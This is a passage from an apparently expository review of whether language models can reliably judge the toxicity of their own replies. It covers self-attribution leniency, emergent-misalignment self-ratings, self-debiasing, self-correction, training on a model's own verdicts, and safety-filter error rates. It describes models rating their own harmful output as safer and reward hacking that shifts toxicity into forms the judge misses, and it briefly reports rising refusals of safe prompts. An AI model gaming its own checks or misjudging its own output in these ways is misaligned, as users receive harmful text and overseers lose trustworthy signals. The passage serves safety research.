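Two further tests by Khullar and colleagues are closer to toxicity because models rated how harmful a piece of prose was. One used fixed texts about ethical dilemmas ("essays"), and its reported results conflict. According to the main text, models more often rated an essay as less harmful when it appeared to be their own. But in an appendix table, where higher values are described as more lenient, only three of the ten models have positive values. The ten values range from +0.74 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to −2.42 for Gemma 3 27B, with an average of about −0.5.

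The signs in the table may be reversed. If the numbers are changes in the harm rating, a negative number means that a model rated the essay as less harmful, and seven of the ten models were lenient. That would agree with the main text, but the paper doesn't confirm this reading, so the essay results don't reliably show even the direction of the effect.

In the other test, models wrote short stories in response to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and then rated how harmful the stories were. The ratings tended to shift most towards leniency when a model judged its own story. This is the best evidence in the study that the bias extends beyond code and agent actions. However, the stories had no reference labels, so we don't know whether the lenient ratings were wrong. Also, a story about a family quarrel may contain nothing toxic.

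An earlier abstract of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, described the bias as robust across ethics dilemmas, factual questions and computer use, and reported that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after being forced to click it. But the 2026 paper describes the bias as weaker and less consistent in its question-answering tests, which include the ethics essays.

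A model would plausibly also be lenient towards its own toxic replies when judging them in the original conversation, since the results for stories were in the same direction as those for code. The size of the effect could be very different, though. Software tests settle whether a patch works, whereas people disagree about whether a remark is demeaning, and this vaguer standard may let the conversation influence the verdict more. But developers train chat models to avoid abusive language, which might make their judgement of it firmer. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 is therefore not an estimate for toxicity. To get one, researchers would need people to label a model's own replies, and then have the model judge those replies in all three formats.

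### Why fixed texts make a self-judge look better

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of texts, because they can label the texts once and reuse them. Such a test can miss self-attribution bias. In the code experiment, a developer who tested the same-turn format on another model's patches would have measured an AUROC of 0.99, but the judge's AUROC on its own patches would have been 0.89.

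A test on fixed texts can also lead the developer to choose the wrong threshold. Suppose the model scores all of other people's toxic texts at least 7 out of 10 for toxicity, so the developer blocks everything above 6. If the model gives its own toxic replies a 5 because it has just written them, the filter will pass them all, even though it caught every toxic text in the test.

The obvious remedy is to copy the reply into a new conversation, as the self-check in *LLM Self Defense* did. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse the processing already done for the original conversation. It also removes earlier messages that the judge may need. A developer could keep them by pasting the whole original conversation into the new one as text to be judged, which still avoids presenting the reply as the judge's own.

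Khullar and colleagues measure the bias relative to the fresh context, so it is zero there by definition, even if a judge is still lenient towards its own work. They have since released ratings for each combination of judge and writer in the code experiment, and these show very little leniency towards a model's own patches in a fresh context. Moving the text to a fresh context therefore seems to remove most of the effect, at least for code.

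Comparisons like this are tricky because some models write worse code and some are stricter judges. One can cancel out both differences by having two models, A and B, judge each other's texts as well as their own. If *h*(A, B) is the average harm rating that judge A gives to writer B, then

leniency = [*h*(A, B) + *h*(B, A)] / 2 − [*h*(A, A) + *h*(B, B)] / 2

Suppose model A gives its own texts a 5 and model B's a 6, while B gives A's texts a 3 and its own a 4, with higher scores being worse. B scores both sets of texts two points lower than A does, and both models score B's texts one point worse than A's. The formula therefore gives (6 + 3)/2 − (5 + 4)/2 = 0, although B would look lenient if we compared only the two scores for its own texts. The same calculation would work for toxicity ratings.

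### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Some evidence seems to contradict the idea that models judge themselves leniently. Fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small set of examples) can make it harmful far beyond the subject of those examples, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) asked whether such models can report the change.

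They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, the models answered 320 prompts designed to draw out stereotypes, insults, offensive jokes and other harmful replies. GPT-4.1 scored the replies, and only the worst of ten replies to each prompt counted. Separately, the researchers asked the models in several ways whether they were harmless or harmful, without showing them any of their replies. The table gives averages over the three sizes, on scales from 0 to 1:

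| Training | Harmfulness of replies | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia answers, then correct ones | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Before fine-tuning, the average harmfulness was 0.07. Across all 15 model versions, harmfulness and self-rating had a rank correlation of 0.79. The models that had become harmful did not describe themselves as harmless, and their self-ratings fell again after retraining.

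The self-ratings improved more than the behaviour. After retraining on correct trivia answers, the average self-rating fell by more than three-quarters, but harmfulness fell by only about two-fifths. This gap came mostly from the two smaller models, which still gave quite harmful replies after their self-ratings had dropped. Someone relying on the self-ratings would have thought these models safer than they were.

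A model could also rate itself as harmful without examining its behaviour. Fine-tuning may teach it to play a malicious character, and such a character would describe itself as harmful. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't rule this out.

Even a perfectly accurate general rating would not identify which replies are toxic. Suppose a model writes toxic text in 5% of its replies and correctly reports that rate. Using 5% as the score for every reply would give an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, and any threshold would either block all the replies or pass them all. A developer might use a general rating to detect that fine-tuning has gone wrong, but a filter has to distinguish toxic replies from the rest.

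General self-ratings can also be badly wrong. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful examples. When choosing whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI fitted them better, the three models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports advice almost always chose the misaligned one. The other three, trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice, always chose the aligned one. Yet for 65% to 97% of the test questions, at least one of their ten replies was harmful.

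These three models also tended not to identify their harmful replies as ones they would give. When the insecure-code model was asked which of two replies it would be more likely to give, it picked its own reply 97% of the time if that reply was mostly harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was harmful.

Weckauff and colleagues also asked each model to rate how harmful its own replies were, which is much closer to a self-check. Compared with the reference judge, GPT-4o mini, all the models rated their harmful replies as less harmful and their harmless replies as more harmful. This may reflect imprecision rather than leniency, because imprecise ratings tend to fall closer to the middle of the scale than the scores they are compared with. The models made the same errors when they rated other models' replies.

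## Does acting on its own judgement make a model less toxic?

A model's judgement of toxicity can block finished replies, change the next word, guide a second draft, or serve as a reward in further training. The last three uses offer another way to test the judgement. If a model can tell toxic text from acceptable text, then people or a separate classifier should rate its writing as less toxic when its own judgement guides it.

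Toxicity has to be measured by something other than the model itself, because a model that uses its own judgements to adjust its output will naturally score well on those judgements. Even then, a fall in toxicity doesn't prove that the model's judgement is sound, since a simple instruction to be polite might have the same effect without the model judging anything.

### Self-debiasing

Schick and colleagues, who introduced self-diagnosis, also proposed self-debiasing, which makes toxic words less likely while the model is writing. At each step, the model computes the probabilities of the next word twice, first from the text so far, *x*, and then from the same text preceded by a prompt that encourages toxic language, such as "The following text contains rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language:". If the prompt makes a word more likely, the model probably associates that word with such language.

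For each candidate word *w*, the method takes the difference between the two probabilities:

Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | invitation, x)

A word gets a weight of 1 if Δ is zero or positive, and e^(λΔ) if Δ is negative, where λ sets how harsh the penalty is. The method multiplies each word's original probability by its weight, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Schick and colleagues never let a weight fall below 0.01, so that no word became impossible.

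Suppose a sentence begins "My brother is a" and only three words can follow (the numbers are invented):

| Next word | Original probability | After the invitation | Δ | New probability, λ = 10 | New probability, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 50% | 45% | +0.05 | 61.7% | 71.1% |
| hero | 20% | 15% | +0.05 | 24.7% | 28.4% |
| moron | 30% | 40% | −0.10 | 13.6% | 0.4% |

With λ = 10, "moron" gets a weight of e^(−1), or about 0.37. This lowers its probability from 0.30 to 0.11, or 0.136 after rescaling. With λ = 100, the formula gives a weight of about 0.00005, so the minimum of 0.01 applies. "Teacher" remains 2.5 times as likely as "hero" throughout, because the method doesn't change the relative probabilities of words it doesn't penalise. Telling the model to write something that is *not* rude would interfere more, since it suggests that the text is related to rudeness. Language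 models of the time also often misread negations.

Schick and colleagues tested the largest GPT-2 on 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to draw highly toxic text from many models. Perspective scored the continuations:

| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 61.1% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 19.2 |
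| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 21.4 |
| List of 403 banned words | 44.5% | not reported |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, in this case Wikipedia articles, so lower is better. The strongest setting halved toxicity but made the model's predictions noticeably worse. Human raters did not seem to notice the decline. On a sample of 100 prompts, they called 87% of the continuations fluent with self-debiasing and 83% without it. They also confirmed the fall in toxicity, from 39% to 20%.

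Banning a list of words requires no judgement from the model, yet it reduced toxicity about as much as the mildest setting of self-debiasing. Some of the improvement from self-debiasing may therefore come from avoiding obvious swear words, which an instruction-tuned model rarely writes anyway. But this can't explain all of it, because adding self-debiasing with λ = 10 to the word list lowered toxicity further, from 44.5% to 36.5%.

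Self-debiasing can fail when the toxic continuation is almost certain. One prompt quoted the start of a threat, and GPT-2 completed it with the same repeated death threat whether or not the method was on. The formula suggests that this happens because the invitation can't make an almost certain word much more likely. If the invitation raises a word's probability from 98% to 99%, Δ is only −0.01, and with λ = 10 the word keeps a weight of 0.90.

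A newer method with a similar aim works on instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, recorded a model's internal activity on texts labelled toxic or non-toxic and calculated a boundary between the two groups. As the model writes, their method favours words that keep the text on the non-toxic side. On hard prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, its toxicity score was 0.426, compared with 0.481 for a method that relies on a separate reward model, at about the same perplexity. Because the boundary comes from labelled data, the result shows that the model encodes toxicity, as the probing studies did, but not that the model's own verdicts are sound, despite the paper's title.

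### Asking for a less toxic draft

A developer can also ask the model to avoid harmful output. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, using chat models that Anthropic had trained with human feedback. They measured stereotyping and discrimination rather than toxicity. When they told a model with 175 billion parameters to avoid stereotypes, and had it first write out how it would do so, its score on a measure of bias fell by 84%. The ability appeared in models with at least 22 billion parameters. The instructions could also make a model overcorrect. On a question about law course admissions, the largest model favoured white students by 3% without the instructions and Black students by 7% with them.

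Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, later found the same ability in a model below the size threshold, with 3.8 billion parameters, and attributed it to the model's safety training. More importantly for self-judgement, Ganguli and colleagues gave their instructions before the model answered. The model never reviewed a draft, so "self-correction" is a slightly misleading name for what it did.

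In *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models*, Krishna (2023) had a model review its own drafts and measured their toxicity. GPT-3.5 completed hard prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, then had to evaluate the toxicity of its last sentence and write a less toxic one, seven times in a row. After one revision, the average Perspective toxicity score fell from 0.31 to 0.18 when the model sampled its words with little randomness, and from 0.27 to 0.17 with more randomness. Later revisions lowered the score by smaller amounts.

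About 70% of the completions became less toxic in the first revision, but about 10% became more toxic, and that share grew in later rounds. The increases in toxicity were small on average. Krishna attributes them to "self-doubt" in the model's judgement. A simpler explanation may be that the model had to write a new version every time, even if the last one was fine. Krishna's instructions for factual questions included keeping an answer that contained no errors, but the toxicity instructions had no such option.

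One of Krishna's examples shows that a model can recognise toxicity in its own text and still fail to remove it. GPT-3.5 pointed out an obscenity in its sentence, then repeated it in the next version, and after seven revisions the toxicity score was still above 0.7. The instructions required the model to include the prompt, which contained the obscenity. In cases like this, judging the model by the toxicity of its final draft underestimates its ability to recognise toxicity.

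### Correction without a diagnosis

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, provide better evidence on whether judgement is what makes revision work. They had six models revise toxic completions to be respectful and non-toxic. In a second test, they told the same models to revise harmless completions to be toxic. Each test ran for four rounds, and two separate classifiers scored the results from 0 to 1. Four of the models scored as follows:

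| Model | Told to remove toxicity (draft / round 1 / round 4) | Told to add toxicity (draft / round 1 / round 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.27 / 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.73 / 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 / 0.19 / 0.15 | 0.02 / 0.78 / 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.65 / 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.04 / 0.84 / 0.91 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 0.63 / 0.36 / 0.31 | 0.03 / 0.88 / 0.96 |

Most of the change came in the first round and followed the direction of the instruction. A milder instruction to add toxicity, without the explicit demand for hate speech, attacks or profanity, had much less effect. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* describes a similar pattern in Zephyr 7B. Toxicity levelled off within six rounds on average, but a single immoral instruction immediately made the model's internal activity more toxic, even if every earlier instruction had been moral.

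To make a draft more or less toxic, a model needs some idea of what toxic language is like, but it may not need to identify what is wrong with that particular draft. Lee and colleagues measured how the instruction to remove toxicity changed each model's internal activity, averaged over 200 other prompts. They then added this average change while the model wrote a first draft without any instruction to be respectful. At the best settings, this reduced toxicity in all six models by more than the instruction had. The change was the same for every prompt, so it could not have depended on the faults of any one draft. Prompted self-correction therefore seems to work largely by shifting the model's general style, which is useful but provides little evidence about whether models can judge their own text.

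The shift didn't make Qwen2.5 7B's text less fluent. Its fluency rating from Llama 3.1 8B stayed at about 8.9 over the four rounds. The wording did become less predictable, as its perplexity under GPT-2 rose from 18 to 27.

The classifiers may overstate how much the revisions helped. In one of the study's examples, the toxicity score fell from 0.98 to 0.001, although both versions begin with the narrator punching a child. The revision replaced a description of rage with one of fear and confusion, and a classifier that relies on tone would score that as much less toxic.

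### Can a model tell which of its drafts is better?

If revision depended on judgement, a model should be able to pick the less toxic of two drafts it wrote. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, using Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason. They had each model complete prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and revise its completions over several rounds. They then drew two versions at random from the same series of revisions and asked the model which was less toxic.

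Mistral's revisions reduced toxicity more often than it correctly chose the less toxic reply. It chose better when it could see the revision history. The DeepSeek model's revisions became steadily less toxic, but it got worse at identifying the less toxic ones. By the fifth round, it did worse with the revision history than without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models can correct their replies without necessarily recognising which ones are less toxic. This fits a general shift in style. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025) also attributes moral self-correction to shallow heuristics, though its evidence concerns stereotypes.

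However, the test was harder than it sounds, because many pairs must have consisted of two nearly harmless sentences. Mistral's completions had an average toxicity score of only 0.053 before any correction. Choosing the less toxic sentence in such a pair would be close to guesswork, so a model could do badly at this and still recognise a clearly toxic draft. The test results are also not directly comparable with the success rate of the revisions, which is based on the first and last versions, while the test used any two.

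In the same study, self-correction reduced Mistral's average toxicity score from 0.053 to 0.043. With written feedback from a separate DeepSeek model, the score fell to 0.022. This suggests that another judge can help remove toxicity that remains when Mistral relies on its own judgement.

### Training on the model's own verdicts

Prompting leaves the model itself unchanged. SDGO, the training method of Ding and colleagues, uses a model's verdicts to change how it writes, with the aim of closing the gap they had measured between recognising harm and producing it. The model receives a request and writes eight replies. It then reads the request with each reply and decides whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is appropriate. These verdicts determine the reward:

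| Verdict on the request | Verdict on the reply | Reward if appropriate | Reward if inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 |
| Safe | Safe | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Safe | Harmful | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The appropriateness verdict stops the model from earning rewards by refusing everything or changing the subject. For example, an unjustified refusal of a harmless request gets −0.5.

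What counts in training is how a reply compares with the other seven:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Suppose the model judges a request harmful, gives six harmful replies, and refuses twice. Each harmful reply gets a reward of −1 and each refusal gets +1, so the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each refusal then has an advantage of 1.73 and each harmful reply has an advantage of −0.58, so training makes refusals more likely.

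Ding and colleagues ran three rounds of training with 2,000 examples each, and the updated model wrote and judged the replies in the next round. The examples included harmless requests in the same disguises as the harmful ones, so a disguise alone was not a sign of harm. The results before and after training were:

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B (before / after) | Llama 3.1 8B (before / after) |
|---|---|---|
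| Successful attacks, disguises used in training | 81% / 0% | 34% / 0% |
| Successful attacks, new requests or new disguises | 51% / 3% | 28% / 0% |
| MMLU exam questions | 76% / 75% | 70% / 69% |
| School mathematics | 94% / 91% | 88% / 90% |
| Wins against GPT-3.5 on general requests | 92% / 93% | 89% / 89% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 2% / 6% | 6% / 10% |

GPT-4o, which took no part in the training, decided whether the attacks had succeeded, so the improvement shows up under an outside judge as well as under the model's own verdicts. The models also remained about as useful, though each of the three usefulness tests had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be noise. Refusals of safe but alarming-sounding prompts rose by four percentage points for both models.

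For comparison, Ding and colleagues trained the original models on safe replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After this training, 6% of the attacks on Qwen still succeeded, and Qwen refused 17% of the safe XSTest prompts. Training on the model's own verdicts therefore worked better than training on examples from a stronger model, at least in this setup. This is strong evidence that the verdicts contained information the model had not been using when it wrote.

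Before training, both models recognised only about three-quarters of the harmful test requests. The reported results imply that training also raised this share to about 99% for Qwen and 100% for Llama. The reward didn't depend on whether the verdicts matched reference labels, so the models may have become better judges or just more likely to call any request harmful. The study doesn't report how often they misjudged harmless requests, which would help distinguish these explanations.

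Training the SDGO-trained Qwen to judge harmfulness better also made its own replies safer. Ding and colleagues trained it on 2,520 harmful prompts with verdicts from Claude, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3% to zero. This drop represents only about nine replies out of 300. But the same training reduced the original Qwen's rate only from 51% to 46%, so SDGO seems to have tied the model's writing more closely to its judgement.

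### Rewarding what the judge misses

When a model is trained on its own verdicts, its errors of judgement affect what it learns. If it misjudges all eight replies to a request as safe and appropriate, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and training does nothing to reduce the toxicity.

The outcome is worse if the judge recognises only some of the toxicity. Suppose a harmless request for a joke gets four openly abusive replies and four subtly demeaning ones, and the judge passes the subtle ones as safe and appropriate. The abusive replies get −0.5 and the subtle ones +0.5, which gives advantages of −1 and +1. Training then makes subtly demeaning jokes more likely. The model's score improves only because its toxicity has shifted to a kind it doesn't recognise. Improving a score without improving what it is supposed to measure is called reward hacking.

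In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), the same model wrote essays, scored them and revised them in response to its own feedback. The paper reports that as the revisions continue, the model's scores can diverge from those of human raters who had the same criteria, even though the model is not being trained.

Ding and colleagues' outside evaluation makes plain reward hacking unlikely for the kind of harm they tested. If the models had only learned to rate their own harmful replies as safe, GPT-4o should have flagged many of their replies to disguised harmful requests. But GPT-4o is also a language model and may miss some of the same subtle toxicity. The attack tests started from openly harmful requests, mostly from AdvBench, and the results don't separate toxic language from other harm. The usefulness tests would not reveal a rise in demeaning remarks either.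 To rule that out, people would have to rate the model's replies to ordinary prompts before and after training.

Other training methods base the reward on something other than the model's own verdicts. *Safety Instincts* (2025) rewards the model for being confident in its reply, because safety-trained models tend to be more certain when they refuse than when they write something harmful. This would presumably also reward a demeaning remark that the model writes confidently. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) has one model play both attacker and defender, while a separate language model scores the replies against written rules.

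A separate judge removes the direct link between the writing model's mistakes and its reward, but this helps only where the judge makes different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of safety judges as training rewards, measured reward hacking and found that the judges shared a blind spot. The model could then still exploit that blind spot if one judge were swapped for another.

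## Is a model's own judgement reliable enough to be the safety filter?

A safety filter decides which replies users see, so it has to catch enough toxic replies to protect users without flagging so many acceptable ones that the chatbot becomes annoying to use. The tolerable error rates depend on how often the model writes something toxic. Most test sets don't reflect that frequency, because they contain about as many toxic texts as acceptable ones.

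Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 replies, of which 100 are toxic. Llama 2 checks them with the error rates that Phute and colleagues measured on its own replies when the question came last (98% caught, 9% false alarms):

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 8,991 | 90,909 | 99,900 |

The filter stops all but two of the toxic replies, but it also flags 8,991 acceptable ones, so only about 1 flag in 93 is right. If π is the share of replies that are toxic, *c* the share of toxic replies caught and *f* the false alarm rate, then

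share of flags that are right = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

When toxicity is rare, the result of this formula depends mostly on *f*. Raising *c* to 100% would add only two correct flags, whereas lowering *f* from 9% to 0.1% would remove almost 8,900 wrong ones, leaving about half of the remaining flags correct.

The true share of toxic replies may be higher. In the shared conversations that Yan and colleagues collected, detectors flagged 1.6% to 3.2% of the chatbots' replies. Even if 2% of replies were toxic, only 18% of Llama 2's flags would be correct.

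How much a false alarm matters depends on what the system does with a flagged reply. A 9% false alarm rate is far too high if the system replaces every flagged reply with a refusal, but if it writes a new reply or asks a second judge, a false alarm adds only some time and computation.

### What fifty replies can show

GPT-3.5 did better in the same study, with no false alarms on 50 benign replies of its own. But a model with a true false alarm rate of 5.8% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 50 trials (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05), so the result doesn't rule out a rate that high. At that rate, the filter in the example would flag about 5,800 acceptable replies, and 1 flag in 60 would be right. Fifty replies are too few to distinguish an excellent filter from one only somewhat better than Llama 2.

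After *n* trials without an error, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Showing that a false alarm rate is below 0.1% would therefore require about 3,000 acceptable replies without a false alarm.

The choice of acceptable texts matters as much as their number. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested ways of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. One way was to ask Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. Another was to use a probe on the model's internal activity:

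| Check | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, legitimate security prompts | Misses, short attack prompts | Misses, very long attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked directly | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| The probe selected for further tests | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |

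Flash wrongly flagged 14% of legitimate questions about computer security, but only 0.3% of ordinary prompts. A toxicity judge would probably also wrongly flag a much larger share of replies that discuss racism than of replies about spreadsheets. The simple probe did tolerably on short prompts but missed nearly every attack hidden in a very long one, so a developer who tested it only on short prompts would have badly overestimated it.

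At Flash's rates for ordinary prompts and short attacks, nearly one in four flags in the example above would be correct. That is much better than Llama 2, but the test used prompts about hacking, and a demeaning remark in a reply may be harder to judge.

### Accuracy compared with separate judges

A self-judge doesn't have to be perfect to be worth using, if the alternatives are no better. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HateBench*, tested eight hate speech detectors on 7,838 texts about 34 identity groups. Six language models wrote the texts, some of them jailbroken, and people labelled them. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, later asked GPT-5-mini to judge the same texts. The false alarm rates below follow from the published counts and scores:

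| Judge | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 8.2% | 17.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 10.4% | 18.6% |
| Perspective | 13.3% | 22.0% |
| TweetHate, a classifier trained on tweets | 19.2% | 8.5% |

GPT-5-mini missed the least hate speech, but TweetHate raised less than half as many false alarms as GPT-5-mini. We can't say which is the better judge, because a different threshold would change both of TweetHate's rates. If these false alarm rates held in everyday use, none of the four could block replies on its own. The rates would probably be lower, though, because the acceptable texts in this test all concern identity groups and many contain swearing.

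Performance also differed widely between target groups. GPT-5-mini's F1 score was 0.96 for texts about Christians but only 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for texts about Black people. A filter could therefore have an adequate average score and still work badly for some groups.

GPT-5-mini wrote none of these texts, so the comparison shows only how well a prompted model can judge text it did not write. The closest thing to a direct test of self-judgement is still the small test in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 judged their own and each other's replies. At least for openly harmful replies, the results depended more on which model was judging than on whether it had written the reply.

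Classifiers trained as safety filters are not always better than a general model. Llama Guard 2 is based on Llama 3, yet Brown and colleagues found it significantly worse than Llama 3 at judging replies to jailbreak prompts. They suspect the extra training made it less able to handle unnatural-looking text. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu and colleagues compared several detectors with human labels for 600 model replies. Perspective and the first Llama Guard agreed with the labels less than 73% of the time. Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation service agreed about 80% of the time.

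The best newer classifiers do about as well as much larger general models, at least on prompts. Yang and colleagues asked eight general models whether prompts were harmful, and the models' average F1 scores over five datasets ranged from 83 to 87. Nine dedicated classifiers scored between 22 and 86. The two lowest were tiny models that Meta designed mainly to detect jailbreaks, so the comparison is unfair to them. The other seven scored at least 67. The smallest model in Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers based on the Qwen3 models, has 0.6 billion parameters and scored 84.5, close to the 86.7 of Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than a hundred times as large.

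A separate classifier can become less accurate as soon as the model it checks is replaced. In Shen and colleagues' study, Perspective correctly judged 81.5% of GPT-3.5's acceptable texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 had used profanity in 53% of its acceptable texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, and Perspective apparently mistook much of it for hate. When a model checks its own text, the developer updates the writer and the judge together, but the model's judgement will not necessarily improve along with its writing.

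There is less evidence for languages other than English, and most of it is discouraging. In the most relevant study, the Chinese test by Kang and colleagues, leading models missed much of the indirect hostility. In their review of related work, Becker and colleagues cite SEA-HateCheck, a test for Southeast Asian languages with few digital resources, which showed persistent failures on slang and implicit hate. They also cite research in which prompted multilingual models often did worse on real-world datasets than smaller models trained for the task. Some separate classifiers, such as Google's ShieldGemma, are provided only in English. A developer can't infer from good English results that either a prompted model or a separate classifier will work in Thai or Tagalog.

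### Cost and delay

Asking a model whether its own reply is toxic requires no labelled data or training, and a developer can change the definition of toxicity by editing a sentence in the prompt. But each check is expensive. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared small trained classifiers with prompted versions of GPT-4o and Claude 4.5. On one task, sorting encyclopedia entries by topic, the prompted models were no more accurate than the small classifiers, and a million requests cost $463 to $2,702 instead of $7 to $11. At those rates, checking ten million chatbot replies a day would cost about $100 with a small classifier and $4,600 to $27,000 with a prompted model. Toxicity is harder to judge than topic, so a developer might still accept some extra cost if the prompted model gave better verdicts.

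A probe adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed the internal activity that the probe reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or some 21,000 times as many. However, a developer has to train a new probe for each model, and a probe also depends on the task and on the numerical precision at which the model runs (*Same Probe, Different Numbers*, 2026).

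Delay can matter more than cost. The optimistic case for self-judgement assumes that the judge sees the finished reply, but chatbots usually show their replies word by word. The system must either hold back the whole reply until the judge has read it or risk showing something toxic and having to withdraw it. A classifier that scores the reply as the model writes it can stop it partway, but must decide before the reply is complete.

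A follow-up question in the original conversation is also faster than a new call. When Yang and colleagues tested their method on Llama 3.1 70B, the check took 0.25 seconds from scratch and 0.015 seconds when it reused the processing of the prompt. This speed gives developers a strong incentive to keep a self-check in the original conversation. However, Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own code too leniently in that setting.

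### Whether the judges make different mistakes

A second judge adds little if it misses the same toxic replies as the first. Suppose a self-judge and a separate judge each miss 20% of toxic replies, and the system blocks whatever either of them flags. If their misses are independent, 4% of toxic replies get past both, but if they miss the same replies, 20% still do. The second judge can also add false alarms. If each judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable replies, together they can wrongly flag up to 4%.

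Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, compared the errors of a probe and two classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get information about weapons. The probe read the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4, the model that the filter was protecting, while the classifiers were separate language models. The probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less computation. The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair using the test data, which makes all the results look better than they should, but a simple average of the probe's and classifier's scores did nearly as well.

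So a check that uses the writing model's internal activity can still add something that a second outside classifier doesn't. But this is little evidence about the model's own verdicts, because a probe learns to detect what people and other classifiers have labelled toxic, whereas a model judging its own text applies whatever standard it has.

Judges from the same company may also share mistakes. On the human-labelled HateBench texts, TweetHate had the highest F1 score. Becker and colleagues then made a new collection labelled by GPT-5-mini, and OpenAI's newest moderation model came first on every measure. They attribute this to the labels and the moderation model both coming from OpenAI. The texts had also changed, so the labels may not be the whole explanation, but a developer who scores one company's judge with another of its models is likely to get inflated scores.

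In the same study, GPT-5-mini detected no hate speech from GPT-5-nano or GPT-OSS, two recent OpenAI models, in 1,836 attempts each. People checked a random 100 replies from each model and agreed with all of GPT-5-mini's verdicts. This is good evidence that hate speech was rare, although 100 replies without an error can't rule out an error rate of up to about 3%. It doesn't show whether GPT-5-mini would recognise hate speech from a related model, because the sample contained none.

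### Training a model to label its own reply

A developer can train the model to give a verdict on every reply, instead of asking for one afterwards. In *SELF-GUARD*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to review each reply and end it with the tag "[harmful]" or "[harmless]". A simple program can then withhold any reply tagged "[harmful]".

SELF-GUARD tries to combine safety training with output filtering. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but new jailbreaks can get around it, and it can make the model less capable. A separate filter checks the output whatever jailbreak the user tries, but Wang and colleagues argue that such filters stop only a limited amount of harmful text and add computation. With SELF-GUARD, the model checks its own reply, using a few extra tokens. Wang and colleagues report that this defended effectively against jailbreaks without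 making the model worse at other tasks.

SELF-GUARD's saving comes from having the model judge its reply in the same turn in which it wrote it. The model therefore sees the user's request as well as the reply, whereas a self-check in a fresh context sees only the reply. GPT-5's ratings of its own code were least accurate in the same-turn format. Training on correctly tagged examples might remove the model's leniency towards its own replies, or the model might learn to tag obvious harm and remain lenient about the rest. One could test this by moving tagged replies into a fresh context and measuring how often the same model changes its verdict.

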